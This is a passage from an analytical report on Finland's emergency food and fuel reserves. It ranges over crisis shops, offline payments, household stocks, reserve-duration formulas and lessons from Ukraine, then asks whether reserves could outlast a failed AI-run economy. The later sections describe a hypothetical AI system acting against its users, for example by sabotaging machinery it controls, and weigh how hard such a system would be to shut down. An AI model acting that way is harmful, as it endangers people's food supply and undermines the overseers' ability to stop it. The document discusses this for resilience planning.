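The agency is testing the idea in Kymenlaakso, a region on the south-eastern coast. It looked for more pilot shops there until January 2026, under procurement rules for defence and security. By April, according to Huoltovarmuuskeskus' tender notice *Toteutettavuustutkimus* (2026), it had chosen the sites and signed up generator suppliers. The accelerated tender was for a six-month study of whether the model could work nationwide. According to Patterno's later listing, *Feasibility Study for the TOIMIVA Concept*, the generators are on their way to the pilot sites and the consultants are also to assess other network models, so the agency has not settled the final design.

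The timetable has probably slipped. Azernews' *Finland creates network of food stores operating in crisis situations* (March 2025) reported that the first shops would be ready by the end of 2025 and the whole network by 2028. The agency now promises to build the national network "in the coming years within the limits of its funding". According to Azernews, the state pays for the generators and shop owners pay the remaining costs. Azernews also reported that the plans cover payment and logistics systems.

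That last part deserves at least as much attention as the generators. A shop with perfect backup power would still have closed in July 2021 if its tills had used the same supplier as Coop's. Two groups, S Group and Kesko's K shops, sell more than 80% of Finland's groceries. Most of the 300 shops will presumably belong to them, and if each group uses one till system, a single fault could close a large part of the network. The agency could test this cheaply during the pilot by asking each shop to open for a day with its data connection unplugged and counting the customers it serves.

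### Paying without a connection

Card payments can work offline if the payment terminal has electricity. The card's chip and the terminal check each other without contacting the bank, and the terminal stores the payment until the connection returns. Someone has to bear the loss if the account turns out to be empty, so banks and card companies limit how much a customer can spend this way.

Sweden depends heavily on cards and has gone furthest in planning for digital payment failures. In 2025 its central bank, the Riksbank, agreed with banks, card companies and retailers that by 1 July 2026 people should be able to buy food, medicines and fuel offline with a physical card and a PIN during disruptions of up to seven days. Denmark has been extending offline payments in supermarkets and pharmacies. Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay cash in shops in October 2024, which means shops keep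 tills and coins on hand and staff stay used to handling cash.

A week of offline payments is a sensible target for a cyberattack or a cable break. In a longer failure, shops would build up payments that no bank had confirmed, and shopkeepers would have good reason to stop accepting more. The state could promise to cover the losses on basic food, which would cost little compared with the cost of shops closing. It would have to make that promise in advance, because shopkeepers may not hear it once the networks are down.

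Cash has no such time limit, but it would have to be kept in circulation. If each person in Finland needed €50 for a week's food, people would have to hold €280 million in notes at the start of the week, and most of it would be in shop tills by the end. Somebody would have to pay it out again as wages, pensions or benefits. A rationing system with free or very cheap basic food would avoid most of this, but it would give the municipalities more work.

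When payment systems fail, people can trade on trust for a while. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, and people went on paying with cheques that nobody could clear. Shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew. The economy carried on surprisingly well, but notes and coins still circulated, and the Irish of 1970 knew their shopkeepers better than most city dwellers do now. A village shop in Lapland could probably keep customers' accounts in a notebook, but a hypermarket outside Helsinki would struggle to give credit this way.

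### What the critical companies can manage

All these substitutes depend on companies, and the best evidence on the companies' digital preparedness is only partly reassuring. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Cyber Survey of Finnish Sectors 2025* (2026) covers 146 companies in 14 sectors (140 companies, according to the agency's annual review cited earlier). The consultancy Accenture interviewed the companies and rated how well each manages cyber risks. The agency reports in *Recent survey* (2026) that the average score was 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, only 0.09 higher than in 2022.

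The rise is so small that it may not be real, especially since the two surveys covered different groups of companies. The 2022 survey had 121 companies, some of them different, and the new one added construction and private security. Almost a fifth of the companies were at a low level.

The weakest sectors were food, ports and shipyards, and transport and logistics, the sectors that would move a food reserve. Across all sectors, companies were weakest at managing risks from suppliers and partners, the same weakness that closed Coop. Although 80% of the companies regarded supply chains as a significant threat, some had no clear idea what services their partners provided.

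Preparation for incidents has improved. The great majority of companies now have contingency plans, at least for their critical services, and the National Emergency Supply Agency partly credits new EU cyber security rules. But few companies practise their plans, and the agency points out that those that don't cannot know whether the plans work.

A company with a low score may still be useful to a reserve, because the ratings measure how well it prevents and handles attacks, not whether its staff could load a lorry with the computers off. Some companies in less digital sectors had deliberately limited their spending on cyber security because they thought that even an attack that stopped all their digital systems would not threaten the business. If they are right, a reserve could call on them when other companies have stopped, but otherwise they have neither protection nor a fallback. The survey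 results can't show whether they are right, but a day's exercise at each company would. The less mature companies also tend to rely on unwritten routines, so the fallback may depend on the knowledge of one foreman who is about to retire.

Finland holds many exercises. The National Emergency Supply Agency reports that its energy programme ran five across several sectors in 2025 and published guides on electricity shortages and emergency power. In a logistics exercise called KETJU25, the transport companies, the fuel pool and the armed forces practised receiving allied troops. The large food exercise in 2026 covered grocery supply in more depth. Companies in the network have asked for more exercises.

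A discussion among managers is useful for finding problems such as two firms relying on the same haulier, but it takes an exercise in which people move real goods to find that the only key to the manual valve is missing. Such an exercise would also measure the share of stores that staff can unload without a network connection, the figure suggested earlier.

### Household stocks as the first layer

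Food stored at home needs no release order, lorry, till or identity check, so it is equally available in a blackout, a cyberattack or a general failure of AI systems. Finnish authorities advise people to be able to manage for 72 hours and are preparing a revised recommendation. Swedish authorities advise a week.

In October 2024 the Finnish National Rescue Association surveyed 1,000 people each in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia about their supplies. The emergency supply agency funded the survey.

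| What Finnish respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Essential medicines, torch and spare batteries | nearly 90% |
| Food for at least three days | about 80% |
| Able to prepare food without electricity | about 75% |
| Battery-powered radio | under 50% |
| Bottled water for at least three days | under a third |

Finland did fairly well in the comparison, but it was measured against a lower standard. Swedes and Estonians were asked about a week's food and water, because that is the advice there, so a Swedish household with five days of food fails while a Finnish one with three passes. When people estimated how long they could manage without electricity, Norwegians said seven days, Swedes five, and many Finns up to three. These are guesses from an online questionnaire that would miss anyone without internet access.

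If the 80% figure is right, about 1.1 million people in Finland have less than three days of food at home. They would need help almost at once, and nobody has a list of who they are. Some have probably just neglected to stock up and have neighbours with plenty of food. Others lack the money or storage space, so advice alone won't be enough for them.

Water is a larger gap than grain. A person needs about two litres of drinking water a day. If taps ran dry everywhere, the two-thirds of Finns without bottled water would need 7.5 million litres a day, or 250 tanker loads, six times as many as the grain ration calculated above. But many waterworks have generators, and Finland has plenty of lakes. Finns also own more clean, lidded buckets and canisters for fetching water from a distribution point than people in neighbouring countries do. Households can prepare at almost no cost by filling a few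 bottles at the tap.

People also need working radios, because every manual substitute described here requires them to know where to go, which shop is open, what the ration is and which water is safe. If the government can broadcast but listeners have no batteries, it would have to use notices and word of mouth, which are slower and more likely to spread rumours. Car radios would help for a time.

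Household stocks give the state time to organize distribution. Suppose it takes one day to reach the ministers and get signed orders to the warehouses, two days to load and mill the first grain by hand, one day to deliver it, and one more for shops to open with customer limits recorded on paper. Over those five days, a household with three days of food would go without for two days, and one with a week's food would have two days' worth left. These durations are invented, but a first attempt at paper-based distribution is unlikely to be faster.

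Moving every Finnish household from three days of stored food to seven would put the equivalent of about 20,000 tonnes of grain in people's homes, or 660 lorry loads that nobody would have to organise in the worst week. It would also make the first hours calmer, because people with a week's food at home could stay there and leave what is in the shops to those without. If half of all households went out on the same afternoon to buy a week's food, shops would have to sell three to four times their normal daily amount, whether or not their tills worked.

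## How long reserves last, and what has to replace them

A week's food at home gives officials a few days to organise the first deliveries. After that, how long a country can last depends on how fast people use up its reserves and how much farms, factories and ports can still supply. Two short formulas describe this relationship.

### Rationing and continuing production

Let *S* be a stock in months of cover. Let *r* be the rationed level of use and *p* the production that continues, both as shares of normal use. Imports that still arrive count as production. The stock shrinks by *r* − *p* each month, so it lasts

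*T* = *S* / (*r* − *p*)

A fuel reserve equal to five months of normal use lasts 10 months if rationing halves consumption and production and imports stop. If production continues at 20% of normal use, the reserve has to supply only 30% of normal use and lasts nearly 17 months (5 ÷ 0.3).

| Use, as a share of normal | No production | Production at 20% | Production at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |
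| 75% | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 10 months | 17 months | 50 months |

Each increase in production makes the stock last longer than the previous one did. In the bottom row, the first 20% adds less than seven months and the second 20% adds 33 months. If production (*p*) reaches the ration (*r*), the stock never runs out. Doubling the stock has the same effect as raising production from nothing to half the ration, so a government with money for only one should compare the cost of a second set of tanks with the cost of keeping a quarter of normal supply going.

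Rationing cannot always bring *r* below 1, because people eat more grain when other food is missing and hospitals burn more diesel when the grid is down. In the earlier calculation for Finland, losing half of all other food doubled the need for grain, so *r* was 2.

### How much time recovery can take

Now suppose production stops completely and then recovers at a steady pace, reaching *r* after τ months. Over that period it averages half of *r*, and the stock has to supply the other half:

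*S* = *r*τ / 2

Nine months of cover at *r* = 0.6 therefore allows 30 months for recovery (2 × 9 ÷ 0.6). With no recovery, the same stock would run out after 15 months.

Recovery rarely starts on the first day. If nothing improves for *d* months, the stock needed rises to *r* × (*d* + τ/2). With a six-month delay, the nine-month stock lasts 24 months, which leaves 18 for recovery. Each month of delay cuts the time available for rebuilding by two months.

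One missing part can cause a long delay. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that large power transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to make. If mills and dairies had to wait 18 months for a transformer, a nine-month grain reserve would run out three months too early, even if people ate grain at 60% of the normal rate and stretched it to 15 months. In that case, a spare transformer could do more for the food supply than several more months of grain.

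The formula suits fuel and flour better than grain, because grain is harvested once a year. It also assumes that production keeps rising until it reaches the ration. If production stalled at 50% of normal while people used 60%, the stock would keep shrinking. After some kinds of AI failure, production might not recover at all.

### The scarcest good and the emptiest region

Most necessities require several goods. Suppose that, with rationing, a country has enough grain to last 15 months, enough diesel for 10 and enough spare parts for its mills for 4. It can make bread for only 4 months. Storing more spare parts could extend that by up to 6 months, until the diesel ran out, but storing more grain would not extend it.

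When goods can replace each other, their months of cover add up. A country with three months of wheat and six of oats, each measured against total grain use, has nine months of grain. Planners therefore need to know which goods can replace each other and which are useful only together. A list of separate targets, such as nine months of grain and five of oil, does not show this.

National averages can also be misleading. If a northern region with a tenth of the population has one month of grain and the rest of the country has 9.9 months, the national average is nine months. At 60% of normal use, that would feed everyone for 15 months if it were shared evenly, but the north would run out after seven weeks unless lorries or trains could bring more grain.

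Migration can also make a region's reserves run out sooner. If half of the southern population fled north, consumption there would rise while the stocks in southern silos stayed in the south. A northern reserve large enough for the region's registered population could then be far too small.

### Finland's war scenario

In its 2026 scenario of a Russian attack on Finland, the National Emergency Supply Agency describes how a long crisis might unfold. The scenario is a planning exercise that follows one invented course of events, not a forecast. The agency asks users to accept its assumptions while they work with it, even those they find implausible. When the agency published the scenario in April, its director general, Janne Känkänen, said a military conflict remained improbable (National Emergency Supply Agency).

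The scenario begins in late autumn with cyberattacks, broken undersea cables and rolling blackouts. More than 20,000 workers with foreign backgrounds leave the country within two months. Between months three and six, Russian strikes damage the oil refinery, the gas terminal in Ingå, southern ports and main transformers. Most filling stations no longer sell fuel, and Baltic shipping almost stops. When the heating fails, many city homes become uninhabitable in little more than a day.

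The loss of the refinery illustrates the problem of the scarcest good, because Finland could make little use of its stored crude at home until engineers repaired the refinery or a ship could take the oil elsewhere.

By months 6–12, stocks fall faster than anyone can refill them, and manufacturing and electricity production run at no more than half capacity. The agency gives no stock sizes or ration levels, so we can't calculate when anything would run out. But the formula shows that rationing would make a large difference. If supplies of a good stayed at 50% of normal, a five-month stock would last 50 months if people used 60% of the normal amount, but less than 17 months if they used 80%.

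Production is also unlikely to stay at the same level. In the scenario, Russia hits sites again after crews have repaired them, and spare parts and technicians become scarce. The infrastructure gradually and permanently deteriorates instead of recovering steadily as in the second formula. Some organisations buy components through informal channels and risk installing equipment with hidden back doors.

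After 12 months, the country can no longer live off its stocks and has to replace what it uses. Stocks become part of production chains instead of a backup, like the flour a bakery keeps between deliveries. The country retrains people quickly for practical jobs. At this stage, the agency considers a loss of trust a greater internal risk than administrative failure.

In the scenario, Finland receives material aid from the EU and individual countries, and Sweden and Norway help reroute freight. That aid counts towards *p*, so a country whose neighbours had suffered the same failure would have to manage with less.

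The scenario helps show which problems would cause others, but it is not evidence of how long each stage would last. Exercises test a little more. In 2026, logistics companies, the fuel pool and the Defence Forces took part in KETJU26, the second exercise in its series. The National Emergency Supply Agency reports that the exercise's greatest benefit was the open discussion, so it probably tested plans more than it tested pumps and lorries.

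### How Ukraine kept services running

Ukraine has lived through the long stage that Finland has only imagined. In mid-January 2026, its electricity demand reached 18 gigawatts, but the power system could supply only about 11, or 61% of demand, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience* (2026). No country can store enough electricity to cover such a gap for long, so grid operators immediately had to use rolling blackouts to reduce consumption to the level of production.

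Here too, local supply differed widely from the average. Some areas, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours or more a day. Households there had electricity for at most 29% of the day, although the system as a whole could meet 61% of demand.

Ukraine kept essential services going partly by building smaller sources of electricity and heat closer to the people who needed them. Small units are harder to target and easier to restore, and they can keep a hospital or waterworks running when the main grid is down. Ukraine also used mobile generators and moved control systems underground, and it improvised many of these measures.

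Fuel reserves helped because those generators needed fuel. The IEA includes emergency oil stocks among its ten lessons from Ukraine and also recommends stockpiling standardised equipment. Repairs go faster when a part from one substation fits another, so a stockpile of parts that each fit only one site would be much less useful, even if it were worth a lot.

Ukraine's grid was nevertheless one strike from collapse in the winter of 2025–26, with its stocks of spare parts depleted, according to *How to make Ukraine a pillar of European energy security*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues also found, in *Lessons from last winter* (2026), that the system had avoided collapse but remained highly vulnerable. They proposed ten measures that Ukraine could complete in about six to eight months, in time for the next winter.

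A country that survives by repairing things is also drawing down a stock of spare parts. If attacks destroy ten transformers a month and factories deliver six, a store of 40 spares lasts ten months. These numbers are invented, but the same formula applies to grain and diesel reserves. Ukraine could get new parts from countries whose factories were still working.

### What Finland's agency learned from Ukraine

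Huoltovarmuuskeskus, the Finnish agency best known for its stockpiles, followed the war in Ukraine for four and a half years and organised study visits for authorities and companies. It published its conclusions on 27 October 2026 in *Lessons from Ukraine for Finland’s Security of Supply*. One of the most important is that a society in a prolonged crisis cannot rely solely on stockpiles, backup systems or the protection of individual functions, but must also be able to adapt and repair itself for years.

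The agency particularly stresses having enough people who can do the work. Like electricity, skilled workers cannot be stockpiled in a warehouse, but a country can train more of them than it normally needs. Other lessons are to spread critical functions over smaller units, repair damage quickly and manage dependence on energy, telecommunications and logistics. The agency also stresses shared information and cooperation with the companies that provide many essential services.

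Suomenmaa's *Raportti* (2026) highlights the agency's advice not to concentrate all control in the capital during a crisis. In the war scenario, however, the state centralises decisions as the war drags on. The two are compatible if the government sets priorities and local officials carry them out, as the scenario also suggests. But local officials would need advance permission to act when they cannot reach Helsinki.

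The agency kept the public version general to avoid revealing Finland's weaknesses. So outsiders can see, for example, that it recommends smaller units, but not whether it thinks Finland has too few grain stores or fuel depots.

Two other Finnish studies looked at how Ukrainians have coped. The Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare (THL) reviewed 288 publications and interviewed 34 experts. According to Demokraatti's *THL* (2026), it found that continuing services had helped people keep going, although the long war had also caused exhaustion, money problems and lasting stress. A ration that keeps people alive would not be enough if schools, clinics and workplaces stayed closed for years.

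The emergency supply agency also commissioned a study of social care, presented in Huoltovarmuuskeskus' *Selvitys* (2026). It found that people in wartime Ukraine needed more help just as the resources for providing it shrank. Services had to move with evacuees, and officials needed current information on where everyone was. Charities, volunteers and local communities were central to reaching people. For a food reserve, this suggests that officials should regularly revise local allocations rather than rely on the population register from before the crisis.

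Both studies identify what seems to have helped, but neither can tell us how much worse things would have been without it.

### Growing food without industry

Ukraine could still trade with countries that had electricity and working factories. A small group of researchers has studied what would happen to food supplies if much of the world lost both. Many of them are connected to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that the engineer David Denkenberger helped found.

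Denkenberger and his co-authors argue in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* that storing years of food is too expensive to compete with other measures. It would also take many years and could worsen hunger today. They would rather prevent the loss of electricity and industry, but protecting the grid against solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulses would, by their estimate, cost roughly $20 billion for the United States and $100 billion for the world, so it may not happen. They therefore also want a backup plan for the near term and in case the protection fails.

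The argument against large food stocks is much stronger for the world than for one rich country. A person living on grain alone needs about 320 kg a year. A year's supply for 8 billion people would be about 2.6 billion tonnes, close to the world's annual cereal harvest. Finland would need 1.8 million tonnes, which would cost about €400 million at €0.22 per kg, plus storage. It could afford that if it bought the grain over several years, but the total would equal more than half of its annual harvest.

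Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how a worldwide loss of electricity would change yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories in the human diet. Such a loss could result from a solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions, a coordinated cyberattack or a pandemic so deadly that people stopped going to work.

The researchers divided the world's farmland into a grid of small cells. For each cell they collected data on yield, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery use, climate and soil. They then fitted a statistical model that relates yield to the other factors and used it to predict what each cell would produce with fewer inputs.

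In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their machines but only about a tenth of the normal fertiliser and pesticides. Irrigation stops wherever it depends on electric or diesel pumps. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides left and work the land with cattle, whose manure is the only added source of nitrogen.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks are gone |
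|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

In Europe, the average fall is about 25% in the first year and 44% after that. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%. Most of Africa loses less because its farmers already use fewer industrial inputs.

Applying these percentages to Finland's 2026 harvest of about 570 kg of grain per person gives a rough idea of what the fields could supply. The table subtracts 31 kg per person for seed and compares the rest with the roughly 320 kg each person would need if grain were the only food.

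| Assumed fall in yield | Grain left after seed, per person | Share of a grain-only diet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 kg | 167% |
| 25%, Europe in the first year | 400 kg | 123% |
| 44%, Europe once stocks are gone | 290 kg | 89% |
| 75%, worst-hit areas | 110 kg | 35% |

In the third row, the state's stock of about 60 kg per person would cover the shortfall for almost two years. In the last row, it would cover only about three and a half months. These figures are illustrations, since the model does not include barley and oats, which Finland grows a lot of. They also assume that no grain goes to animals or is lost in drying and milling.

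### Why the yield estimates may be too optimistic

The model predicts yield per hectare and assumes that farmers still cultivate the same land. If they could sow only half of it, Finland's harvest would be half what the model predicts. The study also assumes one working animal for every five hectares. At that rate, Finland's 880,000 hectares of grain would need 176,000 trained cattle, along with harnesses, ploughs and people who know how to use them, and hardly any of these exist today.

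The fuel assumption is also generous. Moersdorf and colleagues compare 147 million tonnes of available diesel with the 111 million tonnes of oil products that farming uses in a year. The diesel lasts through the first year only if farms get most of it. The researchers leave petrol for critical transport, but food lorries and hospital generators mostly run on diesel too.

Another weakness is that the model compares different places instead of following one place through a crisis. A Finnish farmer who lost the tractor last month lacks the suitable tools, seed and experience of a farmer who has always worked without one. The researchers also left out improved crop varieties because the data were too poor, and they say this probably makes the losses look too small.

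The team tested the model on a fifth of the data, which it had set aside, and judged the fit good. However, the model was less accurate at low yields, the range that matters after a collapse. The model also predicted that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides, which is hard to believe. Even if it fits present-day farms well, it may not predict what happens when those farms suddenly lose their supplies.

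The wider literature offers little independent confirmation. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand global catastrophes. It found that geographic isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation often help, but that no country is resilient to everything. The review counted a factor even if only one document mentioned it, because much of the research is still "small and exploratory". Jehn also worked on the yield model, and several of the review's co-authors have written other studies in the field.

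Factory-made food would still depend on working industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers feeding people on microbes grown with natural gas. Feeding one person would take about 6% of the electricity the United States now produces per person. A country with half its power could supply that much, but it would also need working bioreactors, a gas supply and people to maintain them. According to the paper, this would be very difficult for small groups after a collapse.

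### New Zealand's food and diesel

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have studied these questions for New Zealand, which is isolated and exports large amounts of food. In a 2023 paper in the *New Zealand Medical Journal*, Wilson, Prickett and Boyd found that the country's main food exports contained 3.9 times the energy its population needed. Even if a nuclear winter cut production by 61%, the exports would contain about 1.5 times the energy needed.

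Most of that energy is in dairy products. Lorries have to collect milk every day or two, and large plants dry it into powder. The export figures therefore measure what New Zealand can produce with its industry working, and are a poor guide to how much food would reach people without fuel or power.

New Zealand imports all its refined fuel. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Risk Analysis* in 2024 that its stored diesel would run out within weeks at normal use and within months under strict rationing. Feeding the population on wheat would take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year, compared with 38.7 million for dairy. Farmers could use about 1% of the country's grain land to grow enough rapeseed to make biodiesel for the wheat farms.

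If that worked, farm fuel production would match rationed use and the stock would stop shrinking. This is a calculation, however, and someone would still have to build the biodiesel plants and find the chemicals they need. Finland would also need more fuel because its yields are lower. At 80 litres of fuel and 3.6 tonnes of grain per hectare, growing a grain-only diet for 5.6 million people would take about 40 million litres a year, not counting drying.

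### Evidence from real shortages

Nobody has tested a modern country without electricity or industry, but there is evidence on losing some farm inputs. At Rothamsted in England, researchers have grown wheat on one strip of land without manure or fertiliser since 1843. It yields around one tonne per hectare, a small fraction of what the fertilised strips produce. The yield model predicts a much smaller drop, though the soil on that strip has had far longer to lose its nutrients.

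Cuba lost most of its Soviet oil and fertiliser around 1990. Farmers went back to oxen, people walked and cycled, and food became scarce. Franco and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2013 that Cubans lost about 5 kg on average in the first half of the 1990s. The country avoided mass starvation, but it still had a functioning government, some foreign trade and a grid that worked for part of the day. It had also rationed food since 1962, so shops already had a system for distributing it.

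## Whether such reserves could outlast a failed AI-run economy

Unlike Cuba in the 1990s, a country whose AI systems had stopped might have neither a working government nor a rationing system. Its reserves could carry it until production recovered only if five premises held:

1. The failure leaves the stocks and machinery intact.
2. People can release and distribute the stocks.
3. Enough people can still run basic production.
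4. Other countries can help, or the country can manage without them.
5. Somebody maintained the reserve through all the years when nothing failed.

No published source appears to make this whole argument, so the version below combines evidence on reserves with research on skill and on dependence on AI. The closest published scenario, from the think tank Al Habtoor Research Centre, is one in which every AI system stops on the same day. The think tank considers this unlikely, but expects that it would cause stock market losses in the trillions and national security disasters.

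How hard each premise is to meet depends on the kind of failure.

| Premise | Outage of days or weeks | Permanent loss | System that acts against its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stocks and machinery survive | Mostly | Yes, until parts wear out | Doubtful for anything the system controls |
| 2. People can release and distribute | Only with preparation, because they have days | Probably, after a bad start | Only through channels the system cannot reach |
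| 3. People can run production | Hardly matters | The hardest condition | As hard, with possible interference |
| 4. Outside help | Hardly matters | Essential for medicines within two or three years | Depends on whether other countries have the same problem |
| 5. Maintenance | Essential | Essential | Essential, and people must have done it |

A permanent loss requires all five premises to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding (an arbitrary figure) and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. They are probably not independent, because a country that had stopped practising manual work would have fewer people to open stores, run mills and inspect the reserve. If the premises tend to hold or fail together, the combined chance is higher than 33%, but no higher than 80%.

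### How likely such dependence is

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could make economies depend on AI even if no AI system tried to seize power. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose out to companies that handed their decisions to AI. AI systems work without rest, and a firm can copy them for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. As people became less necessary to the economy and the state, they would lose influence over both.

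In that paper's worst case, the AI systems keep working, but people have little left to spend, so the economy gradually stops supplying what they need. A food reserve would be a poor defence, since normal supply would not come back. Prices might also rise so slowly that ministers never agreed an emergency had begun.

Other researchers doubt parts of this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Unemployment, accidents or new laws might slow adoption long before people who could take over from AI became scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that individual losses of skill and autonomy could add up to wider social effects, but calls this "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods for measuring it.

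A third view is that dependence can be manageable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Most people already rely on power grids they cannot operate, and this works because somebody else can. Similarly, relying on an AI-run economy would require that some people could still operate it.

The director general of Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency writes in its latest annual review that growing dependence on AI and automated systems increases both efficiency and vulnerability. In the same review, the chair of the supply council expects AI to improve preparedness through better prediction and incident management.

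### Premise 1: the stocks and machinery survive

A software failure does much less physical damage than a war. Ransomware stopped Asahi's ordering systems but did not harm its breweries. Dry grain and stored diesel also stay in place when no one is making decisions about them.

However, some equipment and animals cannot withstand a sudden shutdown. Metal in an aluminium smelter begins to solidify within hours of losing power, and a glass furnace can crack if it cools too quickly. Chickens in a closed barn can die within hours when the fans stop. Cows become ill if their milking robots stop and nobody milks them by hand. A country could therefore lose part of its livestock in the first days even if its silos were full.

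Simple local safety systems prevent much of this damage. A relay can start a backup fan when the temperature rises without instructions from a data centre. The premise is fairly safe for a country that keeps such devices separate from its AI systems, and weaker for one that has replaced them to save money. If the AI systems were lost permanently, machines would survive the first day and then wear out, so how long the premise held would depend on the supply of spare parts.

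A hostile AI system is much more dangerous to machinery than one that merely fails. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. People had to get Stuxnet into the plant, but an AI system that already ran a refinery or a grain terminal would have access to the controls. The machines most likely to survive would be those it could not control, such as hand pumps, diesel-driven augers and old tractors.

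### Premise 2: people can release and distribute the stocks

Finland's normal grain ration amounts to about forty lorry loads a day, and ministers can sign a release of grain on paper, so a clumsy manual system could handle the distribution.

The system might exist only on paper, though. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a fallback gives no protection if a firm has documented it but not resourced it. The paper counts human staff as a fallback only if they are employed, can still do the work without AI and practise often enough. It calls the fallback "fictional" where a firm has dropped the manual process. A supply agency could check this by asking each warehouse to name the people who would load by hand and say when they last did it.

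*The Law of Stop* (2026), which studies how authorities could halt AI systems, finds that existing rules on emergencies and recovery do not require organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI. It proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the public a duty to keep essential services going when AI is interrupted. The supervising authority would also need a plan for operating without the systems it might order to stop. Such a plan would make sense for an emergency supply agency too.

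This premise is hardest to meet in a short outage, because ministers may wait for the systems to come back while households run out of food. They could avoid this delay with a standing order for warehouse staff to hand out one week's ration if they hear nothing for three days. A false alarm would cost little, since a week's grain for the whole country is worth about €1.9 million (8,600 tonnes at €220 a tonne). Finland would need to make sure the law allowed this, because the cabinet or a ministry now has to decide on each release.

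If the AI system is working against its users, officials may have to cause the breakdown themselves by switching it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal right and physical means to stop a system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. According to the paper, independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures make stopping easier.

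A reserve would also make it easier for a government to shut down an AI system it suspects. A government with three months of food that it can distribute by hand can switch the system off and investigate, while one with three days of food might leave it running despite the risk. The reserve would help in this way even if it were never used, or would run out before the economy recovered.

### Premise 3: enough people can still run basic production

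If AI were permanently lost, people would have to run the mills, farms and waterworks themselves, and whether they could would depend on how much skill they had kept.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In August 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. That is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a 6% drop. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk said the result surprised him and suspected it was partly due to overreliance on AI.

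Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* raised several problems:

- The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed.
- The endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.
- Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. They may only have changed their habits.

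Another reason for doubt is that doctors found growths less often with AI after the change than they had without it before. The rate with AI was 25.3%, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so patients or working conditions may also have changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, Sánchez (2026) considers the Polish result an early signal that needs further testing.

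A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
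|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

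Experiments with simpler tasks give clearer evidence of cause, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The group that had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

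The first experiment may have exaggerated the effect by keeping weaker participants in the AI group. A second one fixed this with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group answering 71% of problems correctly against 77% for the other group. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who asked mainly for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, but this comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose how to use the assistant. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a problem, whereas someone trying to get a water pump running would probably persist longer.

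People can also learn from AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI during a study session scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, reports that people who asked AI to explain things tended to keep or gain skill, while those who handed over the work tended to lose it. People in an AI-run economy would mostly have handed over the work, so they would probably have lost skill.

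None of these studies tested millers or dispatchers, and they lasted from minutes to a few years. The closest to ordinary work is *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), which studied staff who use AI to plan radiation treatment. Their skill at manual planning had faded. In an interview, one planner worried that in a week-long outage "the ground will give way before we remember how to stand on our own", but the study did not measure this.

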